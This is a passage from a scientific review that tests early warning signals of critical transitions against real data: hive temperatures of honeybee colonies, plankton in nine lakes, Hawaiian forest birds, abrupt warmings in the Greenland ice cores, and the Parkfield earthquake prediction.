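Boettiger and Hastings wanted studies that follow many natural systems and report on those that survive as well as those that collapse. Honeybee colonies suit this design because beekeepers keep many colonies side by side, and colonies often die. The mite *Varroa destructor* and a virus associated with it can destroy a colony within one or two years. Bees keep the brood nest between 33 and 36 °C, so a cheap temperature sensor gives a continuous record of how well a colony is functioning.

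### Ten hives in northern Italy

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, analysed records from two groups of five hives, 4 km apart. In 2018, beekeepers treated one group against mites and left the other untreated, and mites infested it naturally. A sensor in the middle of each hive logged the temperature every 20 minutes from August to November. All five treated colonies survived. The paper's main text describes the infested group as having collapsed, but according to its methods section one of those five colonies also survived, so four colonies collapsed and six survived.

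The study separates three questions that others often merge: whether a colony can go through the kind of transition that follows slowing down, whether an analyst could detect the slowing in realistic data, and whether the signal predicts which colonies will die.

In a published model of a bee colony, forager bees die at a slowly increasing rate until the colony shrinks to zero at a transcritical bifurcation. Recovery should therefore slow down even though there is no fold. Two extended models, one with food stores and one with extra deaths among young bees, have the same structure. A single bee's health might have two stable states, but measuring it reliably requires killing the bee.

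To study detection, they simulated the first model at ten death rates from 0.25 to 0.35 per day, just below the rate of about 0.355 at which the colony vanishes. With 365 days of data at each rate, neither variance nor autocorrelation showed a lasting significant trend, however often the simulated beekeeper took measurements. Significant trends appeared with about 1,600 days of data at each rate, so a beekeeper following one colony through all ten would need about 16,000 days, or 44 years. The simulation also had no seasons and only weak, uncorrelated shocks.

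The model colony needs this much data because it recovers slowly. Its equations give a recovery time of about 75 days at the lowest death rate and more than three years at the highest, so a one-year record covers fewer than five recovery times. (The paper lists recovery rates that would mean 13 to 18 days, but these do not fit a state so close to losing its stability.)

For the third question, the researchers went back to the real hives. They removed the trend from each temperature record and calculated the indicators from all the data up to a given day, as a beekeeper without knowledge of the future would have to. They then calculated Kendall's tau for each indicator, treating a fall as the warning in the case of mean temperature. These are the AUCs for telling the colonies that collapsed from those that survived:

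| Indicator | AUC, daily averages | AUC, 20-minute data |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | 0.32 | 0.53 |
| Lag-1 autocorrelation | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Mean temperature | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Daily minimum temperature | not applicable | 0.48 |

Variance and autocorrelation often rose before a colony collapsed, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in healthy hives. In the daily data, the trend in variance was if anything stronger in the hives that survived. Mean temperature was the best indicator, which makes sense for a transcritical bifurcation because the colony shrinks visibly before it reaches zero.

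Ten hives are too few to establish much about any of these numbers. With four collapses and six survivors, an uninformative indicator would have an AUC below 0.3 or above 0.7 about a third of the time, and an AUC would have to reach about 0.9 to be significant at the 5% level. The best result, 0.66, could easily be due to chance. The poor results are just as uncertain, since an indicator with a true AUC of 0.75 would score 0.53 or less in roughly one such experiment in ten. All the infested hives were also at the same site, so a difference between the groups could come from the site, or from the effect of mites on the bees' heating, rather than from an approaching collapse.

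The alarm dates are more informative than the AUC. The researchers used the best indicator, mean temperature, and set the alarm at the level that best separated collapsed from surviving colonies in these same records. In the daily data, the alarm went off in two of the four colonies that collapsed and in all six that survived. In the 20-minute data, it went off in all ten. The timing may contain some information, because the earliest alarm, on 24 August, came in the hive whose temperature broke down first, on 18 September. Temperature also shifted abruptly in the other nine hives, healthy or not, but only in October, when colonies prepare for winter.

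Temperature was also an imprecise measure of a colony's strength. In four hives, two of which survived, temperature stayed stable between August and October while the number of bees fell. The temperature fluctuations were also strongly persistent, which, as explained earlier, can hide a loss of stability or falsely suggest one.

### Better results from other hives

Other researchers have had more success with hive temperature. In *Temperature as an early warning signal of honeybee colony failure*, Colin, Dakos and colleagues (2025) found in three datasets that failing colonies could be told apart from healthy ones before they died by how they regulated temperature. The archive of their records, *Data from* (2025), covers hives in California in 2016–2017 and in Sydney in 2018 and 2020, measured every 15 minutes. The researchers counted a colony as dead once it had 300 bees or fewer.

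It is less clear how early their signal came. *Early warnings of bee colony failure* (Colin, Dakos and colleagues, 2024) said in its preprint abstract that the colonies could be told apart "weeks before they died", early enough to intervene. The published abstract says only "before they died". Proverbio and colleagues tested the daily minimum temperature because this work had suggested it as a promising indicator, but in Italy it did no better than guessing. They suggest that differences in climate, stress or measurement might explain the discrepancy.

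Arias-Calluari, Colin and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Honey Bee Colony Health Using Temperature Time Series*, used hot and cold weather as a natural stress test. They estimated the fraction of an outside temperature change that reaches the inside of a hive, from 0 for perfect regulation to 1 for an empty box. They suggest closer monitoring once this fraction exceeds about 0.03, when a 10 °C change outside changes the hive's temperature by 0.3 °C. The hives that died began to collapse at about 0.22.

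The sample had 22 hives. Three collapsed, all in a group of 16 followed from January to March 2020. All three showed a warning, which lasted about two to eight days. One of them recovered for a while, then showed a second warning before it died. Two of the 13 surviving hives in the group also showed warnings, one of which lasted ten or eleven days, longer than any warning before a collapse. Three of the five hives with warnings therefore collapsed, compared with three of all 16 hives in the group (19%).

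This result is much better than the Italian one, but it comes from a retrospective test with three collapses. The researchers drew the boundaries between stable, warning and collapsed hives after looking at the same 22 hives. They also defined collapse as the point at which a hive's temperature leaves its normal range and starts to follow the weather. The warning and the outcome therefore come from the same sensor, and the warning zone is partly an early stage of the collapse it is supposed to predict.

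The largest of the three samples is in *Temperature in overwintering honey bee colonies reveals brood status* (Minaud, Rebaudo and colleagues, 2024). The researchers followed 31 hives in France, Germany and Greece through the winter of 2022–2023, with about 35 working sensors in each. Bees survive the winter by clustering around a warm centre, so a living nest has a large difference between its hottest and coldest points. The researchers classed a colony as collapsing when this difference fell significantly below 9.5 °C, and as dead when it fell significantly below 4.4 °C.

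The method correctly separated surviving from dying colonies in 30 of 31 hives (96.8%). It detected the collapsing phase with an accuracy of 83.9% (26 of 31), up to a month before death. But after the winter, the researchers opened the hives, recorded which colonies had died, and chose the thresholds that produced the fewest errors. The accuracy is also hard to interpret without the number of deaths. If five of 31 colonies died, for example, always predicting survival would be right 83.9% of the time. Testing the same thresholds in a different winter would show how much of the performance carries over.

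Both methods measure how well a colony is keeping itself warm now, and neither tests for slowing down. Proverbio and colleagues call this detection rather than prediction, and they think it could still help beekeepers who can't inspect their hives often. They add that an imperfect alert a month ahead could be useful if it lets beekeepers take preventive action.

### Nine lakes

Lakes are the standard example of an ecosystem with two stable states, and some have decades of plankton records. A 2023 study in *Nature Communications* evaluated warning signals in nine such lakes, including Lake Washington and Lake Mendota in the United States, Windermere in England and Lake Kasumigaura in Japan. The researchers first decided which lakes had gone through a critical transition, whereas earlier tests had often assumed that one had occurred.

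They treated the algae and the small animals that feed on them separately, which gave 18 cases. In each case, they looked for a sudden break in plankton density over time. They then looked for a matching break when they plotted density against environmental conditions, which they summarised in one number from water temperature, nitrate and phosphorus. They also checked whether the densities fell into two distinct clusters. A change over time alone was not enough, because a sudden jump in nutrients can shift a lake without a bifurcation.

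Only four of the 18 cases met all the criteria: the algae of Lake Kinneret and Lake Washington, and the small animals of Lake Kasumigaura and Lake Monona. None of the nine lakes had a critical transition in both algae and small animals, so an analyst who measured only one group could have reached the wrong conclusion. The researchers call the classification a best guess, because a threshold response without hysteresis can look almost the same as a critical transition in a record of this length.

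They then tested the signals on the separate records of each plankton genus, cut off before the transition. This gave 44 series that led up to a critical transition and 242 that did not, with a median length of 17 years. They compared five ways of computing the signals and estimated the probability that each would classify a series correctly. The standard method, which applies a moving window and a Kendall's tau test to one series at a time, had a probability of 0.29 in yearly data and about 0.5 in monthly data. Adding each new measurement to a growing window did better, at 0.67 and 0.57. Combining several series in a growing window gave the best results, 0.71 and 0.59, but their uncertainty ranges still included 0.5.

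These figures overstate the signals' performance in one respect. The researchers tried 16 combinations of detrending and seasonal adjustment and kept the ones that worked best on the lakes that did tip, to test a best case. A manager who does not know whether a lake will tip cannot choose the settings this way. For comparison, a rule that never raised an alarm would have been right for 242 of the 286 series, or 85%, but would have missed every transition.

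The study also tested EWSNet, a neural network that other researchers had trained on simulated transitions. In yearly data, one version caught 88% of the approaching transitions but also raised false alarms in 94% of the other series. Because 15% of the series in this sample led to a transition, a series with an alarm would still have about a 15% chance of doing so, and the alarm would add no information. A version with rescaled data raised false alarms in only 3% of the stable series but caught only 8% of the transitions. No single indicator was reliable both for series that tipped and for series that did not.

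Some of the signals computed with a growing window identified series with no transition ahead fairly well. This positive finding was new, since most earlier tests had used only systems that changed. The researchers nevertheless advise managers to measure a lake's stability directly, because a loss of stability matters whether or not a tipping point exists.

### Two Hawaiian birds

The researchers who tested the signals in the hives and lakes already knew the outcome, but conservation managers usually don't. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers* (Rozek, Camp and Reed, 2017) examined two small forest birds, the Hawaiʻi creeper and the ʻākepa, in a refuge on the island of Hawaiʻi. Ecologists disagreed about whether the birds had begun to decline in 2000, when the number of Japanese white-eyes, an introduced competitor, began to surge.

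The researchers had one population estimate per year from 1987 to 2012, based on around 200 survey stations. They calculated autocorrelation, variance and skewness in moving windows of 13 and 6 years, and looked separately at the years before 2000. Kendall's tau never exceeded 0.43. Only one of the 18 trends, a rise in the creeper's autocorrelation, had a slope significantly different from zero, and about one in 20 would do so by chance. The population trends also gave little support for a collapse. The creeper population's growth seemed to slow around 2000, and the ʻākepa population went from growth to no change or a slight decline a few years earlier.

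Rozek and colleagues write that their result could mean there was no transition to detect or that they missed one. The data are not enough to tell which. An autocorrelation estimated from six annual counts has a standard error of up to 0.4, about as large as the total rise they found for the creeper over 20 years. Counting errors made up an estimated 71% of the variation in the raw ʻākepa estimates and 90% for the creeper. They filtered out this error with a statistical model, which may also have removed a real signal. Surveying more often would not help much, because the birds breed once a year.

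The paper calls 25 years an impressive record for land vertebrates, and a longer one than most managers will have. It also notes that managers have no rule for how large a rise in an indicator should prompt them to act.

Laboratory experiments can avoid most of these difficulties. *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment* describes one with control populations, in which the researchers knew which populations collapsed. One of three indicators, the variation in abundance relative to its mean, diverged from the controls about one generation before the collapse. Changes in the animals' behaviour appeared about twice as early.

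## A single historical record: abrupt warmings in the last ice age

Ecologists rarely have more than a few decades of data on the systems they monitor. The Greenland ice sheet contains a much longer continuous climate record, which includes 17 abrupt warmings in the past 60,000 years. Since 2008, researchers have searched the centuries before these warmings for early warning signals. Most used data from the same ice core, yet they have reached opposite conclusions.

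### The warmings and the ice

During the last glacial period, from about 110,000 to 12,000 years ago, Greenland alternated between cold periods (stadials) and milder ones (interstadials). Each jump from cold to mild, called a Dansgaard-Oeschger event, warmed Greenland by 5 to 16.5 °C within a few decades. Greenland then cooled slowly for centuries or millennia, until a faster drop returned it to a cold period. Cave deposits and wind-blown soils far from Greenland contain traces of similar changes.

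Researchers number the events backwards in time, so DO-1 is the warming about 14,700 years ago. Most studies cover DO-1 to DO-16 and the end of the Younger Dryas, the last cold period, about 11,700 years ago.

Researchers still dispute the cause of the warmings. Many link them to the Atlantic overturning circulation, which was weak in cold periods and strong in mild ones. Volcanic eruptions, a rapid loss of sea ice or fresh water from melting ice sheets may have triggered the change, or the ocean, ice and atmosphere may oscillate on their own. Warning signals matter to this dispute because critical slowing down should precede a bifurcation but not a noise-induced transition.

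Nobody measured the temperature, so researchers infer it from oxygen atoms in the ice. A small share of the oxygen in water is oxygen-18, which is heavier than the common oxygen-16. Water molecules with the heavy atom condense more readily, so air that cools on its way to Greenland loses them first, and snow from a colder journey contains fewer. If R is the ratio of heavy to light oxygen, the measure is

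δ¹⁸O = (R in the sample / R in a standard − 1) × 1000

δ¹⁸O is an imperfect measure of temperature. Across three of the events, one degree of warming changed δ¹⁸O by 0.34 to 0.68 units, so a rise of 4 units could mean a warming of 6 °C or 12 °C. δ¹⁸O also depends on where the moisture came from and the season in which the snow fell. In a 2024 modelling study by Buizert and colleagues, winter sea ice in the North Atlantic affected δ¹⁸O during the events more than the temperature at the drilling site did.

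The most widely used core comes from the North Greenland Ice Core Project (NGRIP). Researchers dated it by counting annual layers and measured δ¹⁸O in 5 cm slices, which cover 2.4 years on average. Diffusion in the snow and ice blurs the signal further, over about five years in the cold periods, when the layers are thin.

### Both signals or neither

Two of the eight climate shifts that Dakos and colleagues studied in 2008 were warmings of this kind, DO-1 and the end of the Younger Dryas. Their evidence was rising autocorrelation. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, objected that a rise in autocorrelation alone cannot indicate an approaching bifurcation.

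Ditlevsen and Johnsen based their argument on the ratio of the variance, s²/(2k), to the recovery time, 1/k. This ratio is s²/2, which depends only on the strength of the shocks. If that strength is constant, variance and recovery time must grow in proportion. Autocorrelation could rise before a bifurcation while the variance stayed the same only if the shocks happened to weaken in step with the recovery rate. Ditlevsen and Johnsen considered this implausible, so they required both indicators to rise.

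They first simulated a double-well system in two ways, once with conditions drifting towards a fold and once with constant conditions until a chance jump occurred. Only the first simulation gave a warning. They then lined up the Dansgaard-Oeschger events in the NGRIP record and calculated variance and autocorrelation in moving windows. No event had a significant rise in both beforehand. They concluded that the events were noise-induced, with "very limited predictability", citing an earlier finding that the waits between events fit an exponential distribution, as they would if the risk of an event were constant.

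This conclusion is stronger than the evidence. A missing signal counts against a bifurcation only if the analysis would have detected a signal that was there. In the paper's own simulation, autocorrelation was harder to detect than variance, and a test that requires both indicators can't be more sensitive than the weaker one. The details of the data are also unclear. The text describes 17 events at a resolution of about one year, a figure caption describes 25 events at about five years, and Boers later described the series as having 50-year steps.

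### Searching the fast fluctuations

Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues (2011), in *Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, averaged the indicators over many events and found weak warning signals, which they considered most consistent with a bifurcation. A single strong event can dominate such an average. Their intervals also ran from one warming to the next, so they included the mild periods, when fast fluctuations are generally smaller. Variance therefore rises as the window moves from a mild period into a cold one, for a reason unrelated to the next warming. When Rypdal restricted the average to the cold periods, it was no longer significant.

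Rypdal (2016), in *Early-Warning Signals for the Onsets of Greenland Interstadials*, proposed examining the record's fast fluctuations separately. The warmings take decades, so the process that loses stability may also work on a scale of decades, and slower variability could hide its warning signals. He isolated the fast fluctuations with wavelets, short bursts of waves that an analyst slides along the record to measure how strongly it fluctuates at a given period and time. He estimated variance from the strength of fluctuations with periods of 40 to 60 years. In place of autocorrelation he used the local Hurst exponent, which measures how slowly correlations fade. It is 0.5 for a series without memory and close to 1 for one with a very long memory.

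The fast fluctuations grew significantly when averaged over all 17 warmings. Individually, only DO-1 and DO-8 had a significant rise in the strength of these fluctuations, and only DO-1 had a significant rise in the Hurst exponent.

Boers (2018) tested the idea on finer data in *Early-warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events in a high-resolution ice core record*. He interpolated the raw NGRIP measurements to 5-year steps, whereas Rypdal had used 20-year averages, and filtered out fluctuations slower than 100 years. He calculated variance and autocorrelation in 200-year windows, and repeated the search with wavelets for periods of 10 to 50 years. The table gives the number of cold periods, out of 17, in which each indicator rose significantly. The threshold is a number that would rarely be exceeded by chance.

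| Indicator | δ¹⁸O | Dust | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance | 12 | 2 | 9 |
| Autocorrelation | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Variance and autocorrelation together | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Strength of 10–50-year fluctuations | 12 | 5 | 9 |
| Local Hurst exponent | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Both wavelet indicators together | 7 | 4 | 4 |

Boers concluded that the events were neither purely noise-induced nor directly forced from outside. Periods of 10 to 50 years seemed too short for the ocean circulation alone. Dust, which reflects the winds, gave few signals, so he also thought the atmosphere was an unlikely trigger. He favoured sea ice. The case is weaker for autocorrelation, which reached but did not exceed its threshold and did no better in δ¹⁸O than in dust. Boers compared 55 period bands, and the 10–50-year band was among the best. A fair threshold for the best band would have to come from the same search.

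He wrote that the signals have little predictive power because a forecaster using them would raise many false alarms and would not know how soon the event would come.

Lohmann (2025), in *Direct test for critical slowing down before Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, cites his own 2019 study of dust records from several Greenland sites, which found that the warmings can be predicted well in advance. This would be possible if the system oscillated by itself, but not if the process were purely random. However, also in 2019, Lohmann and Ditlevsen concluded from the δ¹⁸O record that the events were predominantly noise-induced, so the conclusion seems to depend on which variable is analysed.

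### How many signals chance produces

A test at the 5% level, applied to 17 events, should give 0.85 false positives on average even if no warming had a real precursor. If the events are independent, the probability of exactly j false positives is

(number of ways to choose j events from 17) × 0.05^j × 0.95^(17−j)

Adding up these terms gives the chance of at least a certain number:

| Signals among 17 events | Probability by chance |
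|---|---|
| 1 or more | 58% |
| 2 or more | 21% |
| 3 or more | 5.0% |
| 4 or more | 0.9% |
| 5 or more | 0.1% |

Rypdal's two events with stronger fluctuations could easily have arisen by chance. The probability of at least three false positives among the 17 events is 5.03%, so a strict 5% rule requires four signals. If two indicators are independent, both give a false positive before the same event in only 1 of 400 cases, so the probability of at least one joint false positive among 17 events is about 4%.

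Boers's threshold for variance was nine significant rises, not four. He obtained it by picking 17 random points in the record, counting the significant rises before them, and repeating this 10,000 times. A threshold of nine implies that roughly 30% of random stretches had a "significant" rise in variance, six times the nominal rate of 5%. Some of these stretches would have included a change from a mild to a cold period, but the figure also raises doubts about the test for individual events. A researcher who assumed the 5% rate would have considered it practically impossible for Boers's 12 signals to arise by chance.

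The calculation addresses only whether the signals could have arisen by chance. Five signals among 17 events are strong evidence that something changed before the warmings, but the change could have been in the shocks or in the ice.

### The same events in four cores

Hummel, Boers and Rypdal (2025), in *Inconclusive early warning signals for Dansgaard-Oeschger events across Greenland ice cores*, first repeated the 2018 analysis. They found 11 variance signals instead of 12, because the twelfth had come from a calculation that used the wrong series.

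They then changed the significance test. Any record is a sum of waves with different periods, and shifting each wave by a random amount produces a surrogate with the same variance and autocorrelation. Boers had made surrogates of the indicator. The new study instead made 10,000 surrogates of the ice-core record for each cold period, leaving the slowest waves unshifted to preserve gradual trends, and calculated the indicator for each surrogate. Any drift that the windows and filters create therefore appears in the surrogates too. This change alone reduced the number of variance signals from 11 to 4 and autocorrelation signals from 7 to 2.

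After some smaller changes, variance rose significantly before five events and the strength of fast fluctuations before four. Both counts are higher than chance would normally produce. Autocorrelation rose before only two events, and the Hurst exponent and a direct estimate of the recovery rate each rose before one, which is within the range expected by chance. In all five cold periods with rising variance, variance and the estimated recovery rate were only weakly related. DO-12 was the only event before which variance, autocorrelation and the recovery rate all gave a significant warning signal.

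Hummel and colleagues also compared six records from four cores. All the cores contain the same warmings, so a real climate signal should appear in several of them. No warming had a significant rise in the same indicator in all six records. Each record had between zero and five variance signals and between zero and four autocorrelation signals. The GRIP and GISP2 cores were drilled about 28 km apart on the summit of the ice sheet, and both records have 20-year steps, but GISP2 had four autocorrelation signals and GRIP had none.

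Limitations of the data explain some of the disagreement. Different laboratories measured the two summit cores, and GISP2 has 12 missing values in its cold periods. Twenty-year steps may also be too coarse to capture fluctuations of a few decades. The finer records, from NGRIP and the NEEM core further north-west, showed fairly consistent signs of growing variability for DO-1, DO-6 and DO-12. But snow accumulates more slowly at these two sites than at the summit, and disturbances after snowfall can affect the fastest fluctuations there. The researchers could not exclude such local effects and wrote that the evidence neither supports nor refutes a bifurcation.

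### Volcanic eruptions as a test of recovery

Variance and autocorrelation are indirect signs of slow recovery. In a laboratory, researchers can measure recovery directly by disturbing a system and timing its return to normal. Lohmann used volcanic eruptions as the disturbances, because their sulphur cools the climate for a few years and leaves a layer in the same ice.

He started with 780 eruptions in the NGRIP core, each with at least about half as much sulphur as Tambora's 1815 eruption, and dropped 34 that coincided with an abrupt transition. Single eruptions differ in latitude, season and size, but the average of many should be a constant disturbance. For each eruption he took 100 years of data, removed the trend, and subtracted the mean of the 50 years before it. He then divided each cold and mild period into thirds and averaged the responses within each third. The average sulphur peak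 stayed the same from the first third to the last, which supports the assumption of a constant disturbance.

Besides δ¹⁸O, he examined the thickness of the annual layers, dust, and five chemical impurities. The response to the 526 eruptions in cold periods showed no sign of critical slowing down. In all eight measures, it was the same whether an eruption occurred early in the period or shortly before the warming.

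In the standard fold, the recovery rate falls with the square root of the distance to the threshold, which gives an estimate of the effect Lohmann might have missed. If conditions drift steadily to the threshold over a cold period, recovery takes √5, or about 2.2, times as long in the middle of the last third as in the middle of the first. A difference of that size should be visible in an average of 160 to 185 eruptions, provided that eruptions push the climate in the direction that is losing stability and that the ice contains a trace of it. The result therefore counts against a simple approach to a fold, but it does not rule out a rate-induced transition or an early jump that left no time for much slowing. Lohmann notes that eruptions may have triggered some of the warmings.

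The 220 eruptions in mild periods gave a different result. In δ¹⁸O, dust and sodium (mostly from sea salt), the response in the last third was stronger than before and seemed to last about two years longer. This suggests that the climate did recover more slowly before the abrupt coolings. However, the other five measures did not change, only 74 eruptions fell in the last third, and the averages were too noisy to time the recovery reliably. A shift in the season of snowfall could also have changed the strength of the δ¹⁸O response. The result agrees with a 2024 study by Mitsui and Boers, which found robust warning signals before coolings in the δ¹⁸O and dust of three cores. If the Atlantic circulation weakened or stopped, as is feared today, the change would resemble the coolings more than the warmings.

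Lohmann also calculated the usual indicators and found that variance increased before the warmings in all eight measures, although their responses to eruptions showed no sign of slowing. Before the coolings, dust responded more slowly to eruptions, but its variance did not rise.

Part of the rise in variance before the warmings comes from how the ice preserves the record. In 19 of 22 cold periods the annual layers became thicker towards the warming, by about 13% over a period of average length. Thicker layers are less blurred and so keep more of the original fluctuation. Lohmann estimated that this alone could raise the variance by up to 8%. Ditlevsen and Johnsen had assumed that smoothing in the ice does not depend on the transitions and so creates no bias. In mild periods the layers became about a third thinner towards the cooling, which should reduce the variance by up to 22%. The rise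 in variance before the coolings is therefore probably stronger than it appears in the record, and the smaller rise before the warmings is probably weaker. Overall, Lohmann had low confidence in a precursor before the warmings.

### Memory and variance in one model

Two Bayesian studies from 2025, one led by Myrvoll-Nilsen and the other by Hallali, reported rising autocorrelation in five of the 17 cold periods. Five such signals would occur by chance about once in 800 tries. *Bayesian identification of early warning signals for long-range dependent climatic time series* (Sørbye, Myrvoll-Nilsen and Rue, 2026) traced the result to an assumption in the model.

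The earlier model had shocks of constant strength, so a single recovery rate determined both the variance and the autocorrelation. If stronger shocks increase the variance, that model can fit the increase only with a slower recovery, which implies a rise in autocorrelation that isn't in the data. The new model lets the variance change separately. It also allows for long memory, in which correlations fade much more slowly than exp(−kD), and includes a Hurst exponent, estimated for the start and the end of each cold period.

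The highest probability that the exponent had risen during any cold period was 90%, short of 95%. The five periods in which earlier studies found signals are among the six with the largest estimated growth in variance, and in three of the five the estimated exponent fell. For the cold period before DO-12, Hummel and colleagues' strongest candidate, the probability of a rise was only 25%. When Sørbye and colleagues also gave the earlier model a separate variance, one signal remained, in a period with 70 measurements, and they considered it spurious.

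In simulations, the new method had a false-positive rate below 1%, but it detected only 29% of real increases in series of 200 points and 53% in series of 500. Kendall's tau on moving windows detected 18% and 31%. Thirteen of the 17 cold periods have fewer than 500 measurements, and measurement noise in the ice would make a real increase harder to find than in the clean simulated series.

### What one record can settle

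Suppose that memory increased before all 17 warmings by amounts like those in the simulations, and that the method had a 29% chance of detecting each increase. The probability of detecting none would then be 0.71^17, or about 0.3%, so the hypothesis that slowing down of that size precedes every warming is hard to maintain. The warmings may not all have had the same cause, however. If slowing down preceded only three of them, the probability of detecting none would be 36%, so the record cannot rule out that a few were bifurcations.

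The record also has no comparison group. Every cold period in it ended in a warming, so researchers cannot count false alarms in cold periods that did not. They have to use surrogates or random stretches instead, and using different surrogates removed most of the signals in the study by Hummel and colleagues. Selecting known transitions, which Boettiger and Hastings criticised, is unavoidable here.

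Additional cores help to separate climate from local noise, but they contain the same events. All of the tests have also been retrospective, and researchers designed each new method after reading about earlier results on the same 17 warmings. A method fixed now and applied to the older half of the glacial period would come closer to a prospective test, and Lohmann expects volcanic records for that half to become available. Researchers could also use the newer EGRIP core, where Brashear and colleagues found in 2025 that fast fluctuations in δ¹⁸O weakened before the warmings, the reverse of the expected signal.

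Some climate models now produce similar warmings spontaneously, and researchers can run them many times. Lohmann proposes adding volcanic eruptions to these simulations to check whether the recovery from eruptions would reveal an approaching transition. Nobody has yet done this, and the result would apply to the real ice age only to the extent that the model reproduces the mechanism that caused the real warmings.

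## Predictions made in advance: earthquakes and the Parkfield experiment

All the tests on the Greenland record were retrospective, because the warmings happened long before anyone looked for signals. Seismologists, by contrast, can publish a prediction and wait for the outcome. In 1985 they did this for a stretch of the San Andreas fault near Parkfield, a small town about halfway between San Francisco and Los Angeles, and they installed instruments around that part of the fault.

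An earthquake resembles a critical transition in that slow pressure leads to an abrupt change. Two plates move past each other at a few centimetres a year while friction locks the fault between them, so stress builds for decades until the fault slips within seconds. If the stress builds steadily, the date of the next earthquake might be predictable from the dates of earlier ones. The Parkfield experiment tested this idea, and also whether the fault shows signs of an earthquake in the last days or hours before it.

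### Six earthquakes and a straight line

Bakun and Lindh (1985), in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*, listed earthquakes of about magnitude 6 near the town in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966. The intervals between them were 24, 20, 21, 12 and 32 years, an average of about 22. The earthquakes also looked alike. Those of 1934 and 1966 started in the same place, each 17 minutes after a magnitude 5.1 foreshock. Seismologists call a rupture that repeats in this way a "characteristic earthquake".

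The 1934 earthquake came about ten years too early for a regular pattern. Bakun and Lindh explained it with a model in which stress rises at a constant rate to a fixed threshold. The locked part of the fault falls behind by 2.8 cm a year and slips about 60 cm in each earthquake, so a full cycle takes about 21 years. In this model, a disturbance can occasionally set off an earthquake early, but an earthquake cannot come late. Bakun and Lindh suspected that a magnitude 5 shock had set off the 1934 earthquake 55 hours later. They pointed out that the 1966 earthquake came 44 years, or two normal intervals, after the one in 1922.

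They therefore left out 1934, numbered the other earthquakes 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and fitted a straight line:

year = 1836.2 + 21.7 × number

The line predicts 1988.0 for earthquake number 7. The five dates scatter around the line with a standard deviation of about 1.1 years, and the uncertainty for a new earthquake is larger, about 1.6 years. With so few points, a 95% interval extends 3.18 times that uncertainty in each direction. This gives 1988.0 ± 5.2 years, so the earthquake should have occurred before 1993.

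Fitting the line to all six dates gives 1983 ± 17 years, so leaving out one earthquake narrowed the window by more than two thirds.

Bakun and Lindh wrote in a note that the 95% interval had extremely limited significance. They also gave two lower probabilities for an earthquake by spring 1993, 67% from an analysis of long-term probabilities and 31% from assuming a constant risk regardless of when the last earthquake occurred. The US National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council endorsed the 95% forecast, which was the first earthquake prediction it had ever approved, according to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993).

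### Savage's criticism

In *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, Savage (1993) objected that a two-sided window made no sense in 1985, when the earthquake was known not to have happened yet. He argued that the remaining 5% probability should all lie on the late side. With five data points, the one-sided 95% limit is 2.35 times the uncertainty instead of 3.18 times, which puts it 3.8 years after 1988.0. By this reckoning, the forecast had already failed in October 1991.

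His main criticism was that the forecast ignored less contrived explanations of the same dates, such as one that keeps the 1934 earthquake in the sequence. He argued that even if an earthquake had come in time, those explanations would have accounted for it better. The error is related to the prosecutor's fallacy, because a good fit to one hypothesis is weak evidence for it until someone has checked how well the others fit.

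The alternatives give very different probabilities. A common assumption is that the logarithms of the intervals between earthquakes follow a normal distribution, with a typical interval m and a spread σ. The share of intervals shorter than t is then Φ(ln(t/m)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Savage fitted m = 21 years and σ = 0.35 to the five Parkfield intervals. With these values, 36% of intervals are shorter than the 18.5 years elapsed by 1985, and 75% are shorter than the 26.5 years that would have elapsed by 1993. If no earthquake had occurred by 1985, the chance of one by 1993 was therefore (75 − 36)/(100 − 36), or about 60%. This agrees with the "60 ± 20 per cent" in Savage (1991), *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*.

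Roeloffs and Langbein (1994), in *The Earthquake Prediction Experiment at Parkfield, California*, review two other versions. One takes its spread from repeating earthquakes around the world, and the other adds two possible Parkfield earthquakes, in 1877 and 1908, found in a later search of historical sources. The last column below shows how surprising the actual 38-year interval would be under each assumption.

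| Assumption about the intervals | Chance of an earthquake between 1985 and 1993 | Chance of an interval of 38 years or more |
|---|---|---|
| Spread from repeating earthquakes worldwide (m = 21, σ = 0.21) | 82% | 0.2% |
| Spread from the five Parkfield intervals (m = 21, σ = 0.35) | 60% | 4% |
| With the possible events of 1877 and 1908 (m = 12.9, σ = 0.70) | 50% | 6% |
| Constant risk, mean interval 21.9 years | 31% | 17% |

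The predicted earthquake had not occurred by 1993. The 95% forecast implied a 5% probability of that outcome and the constant-risk model 69%, so the outcome was about 14 times as probable under constant risk. One outcome can't establish that Parkfield earthquakes are random, but it is strong evidence against the 95% forecast.

A looser forecast came true. In 1988 a working group estimated a more than 90% chance of a magnitude 6 earthquake at Parkfield within 30 years, the highest for any part of the San Andreas fault. With a constant risk over time, the chance would have been 75%, so the forecast's success is only weak evidence that the intervals between earthquakes are regular.

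### Instruments and alerts

Researchers also looked for short-term warnings, partly because of two reports from 1966. Visitors noticed fresh cracks along the fault twelve days before that year's earthquake, and an irrigation pipe across the fault broke nine hours before it. Slow slip of the fault before it ruptured could have caused both.

By 1994, 21 networks of instruments were monitoring Parkfield for such signs. Seismometers located every earthquake above magnitude 1. Creepmeters across the fault could measure slip of a hundredth of a millimetre, and strainmeters in boreholes could detect deformation of one part in a billion. A laser measured the lengths of 18 lines across the area three times a week, to within a millimetre. Other instruments recorded the water level in wells, the magnetic field and the electrical resistance of the ground.

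The researchers defined five alert levels and fixed the thresholds in advance for six of the networks. At the highest, level A, scientists would tell the state's emergency office that there was a 37% chance of the magnitude 6 earthquake within 72 hours. A single earthquake of magnitude 4.5 or more near the starting point of the 1966 rupture was enough for level A. With one such magnitude 6 earthquake every 22 years, the chance in an average 72-hour period is about 0.04%, roughly a thousandth of the level A estimate.

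The designers expected a level A alert about every 55 months, with two out of three false. Alerts would be in force less than 0.2% of the time. But if a third of them were correct, a magnitude 6 earthquake would occur about every 14 years, whereas the average interval at Parkfield was 22 years. The 37% probability therefore made sense only while people believed that an earthquake was due.

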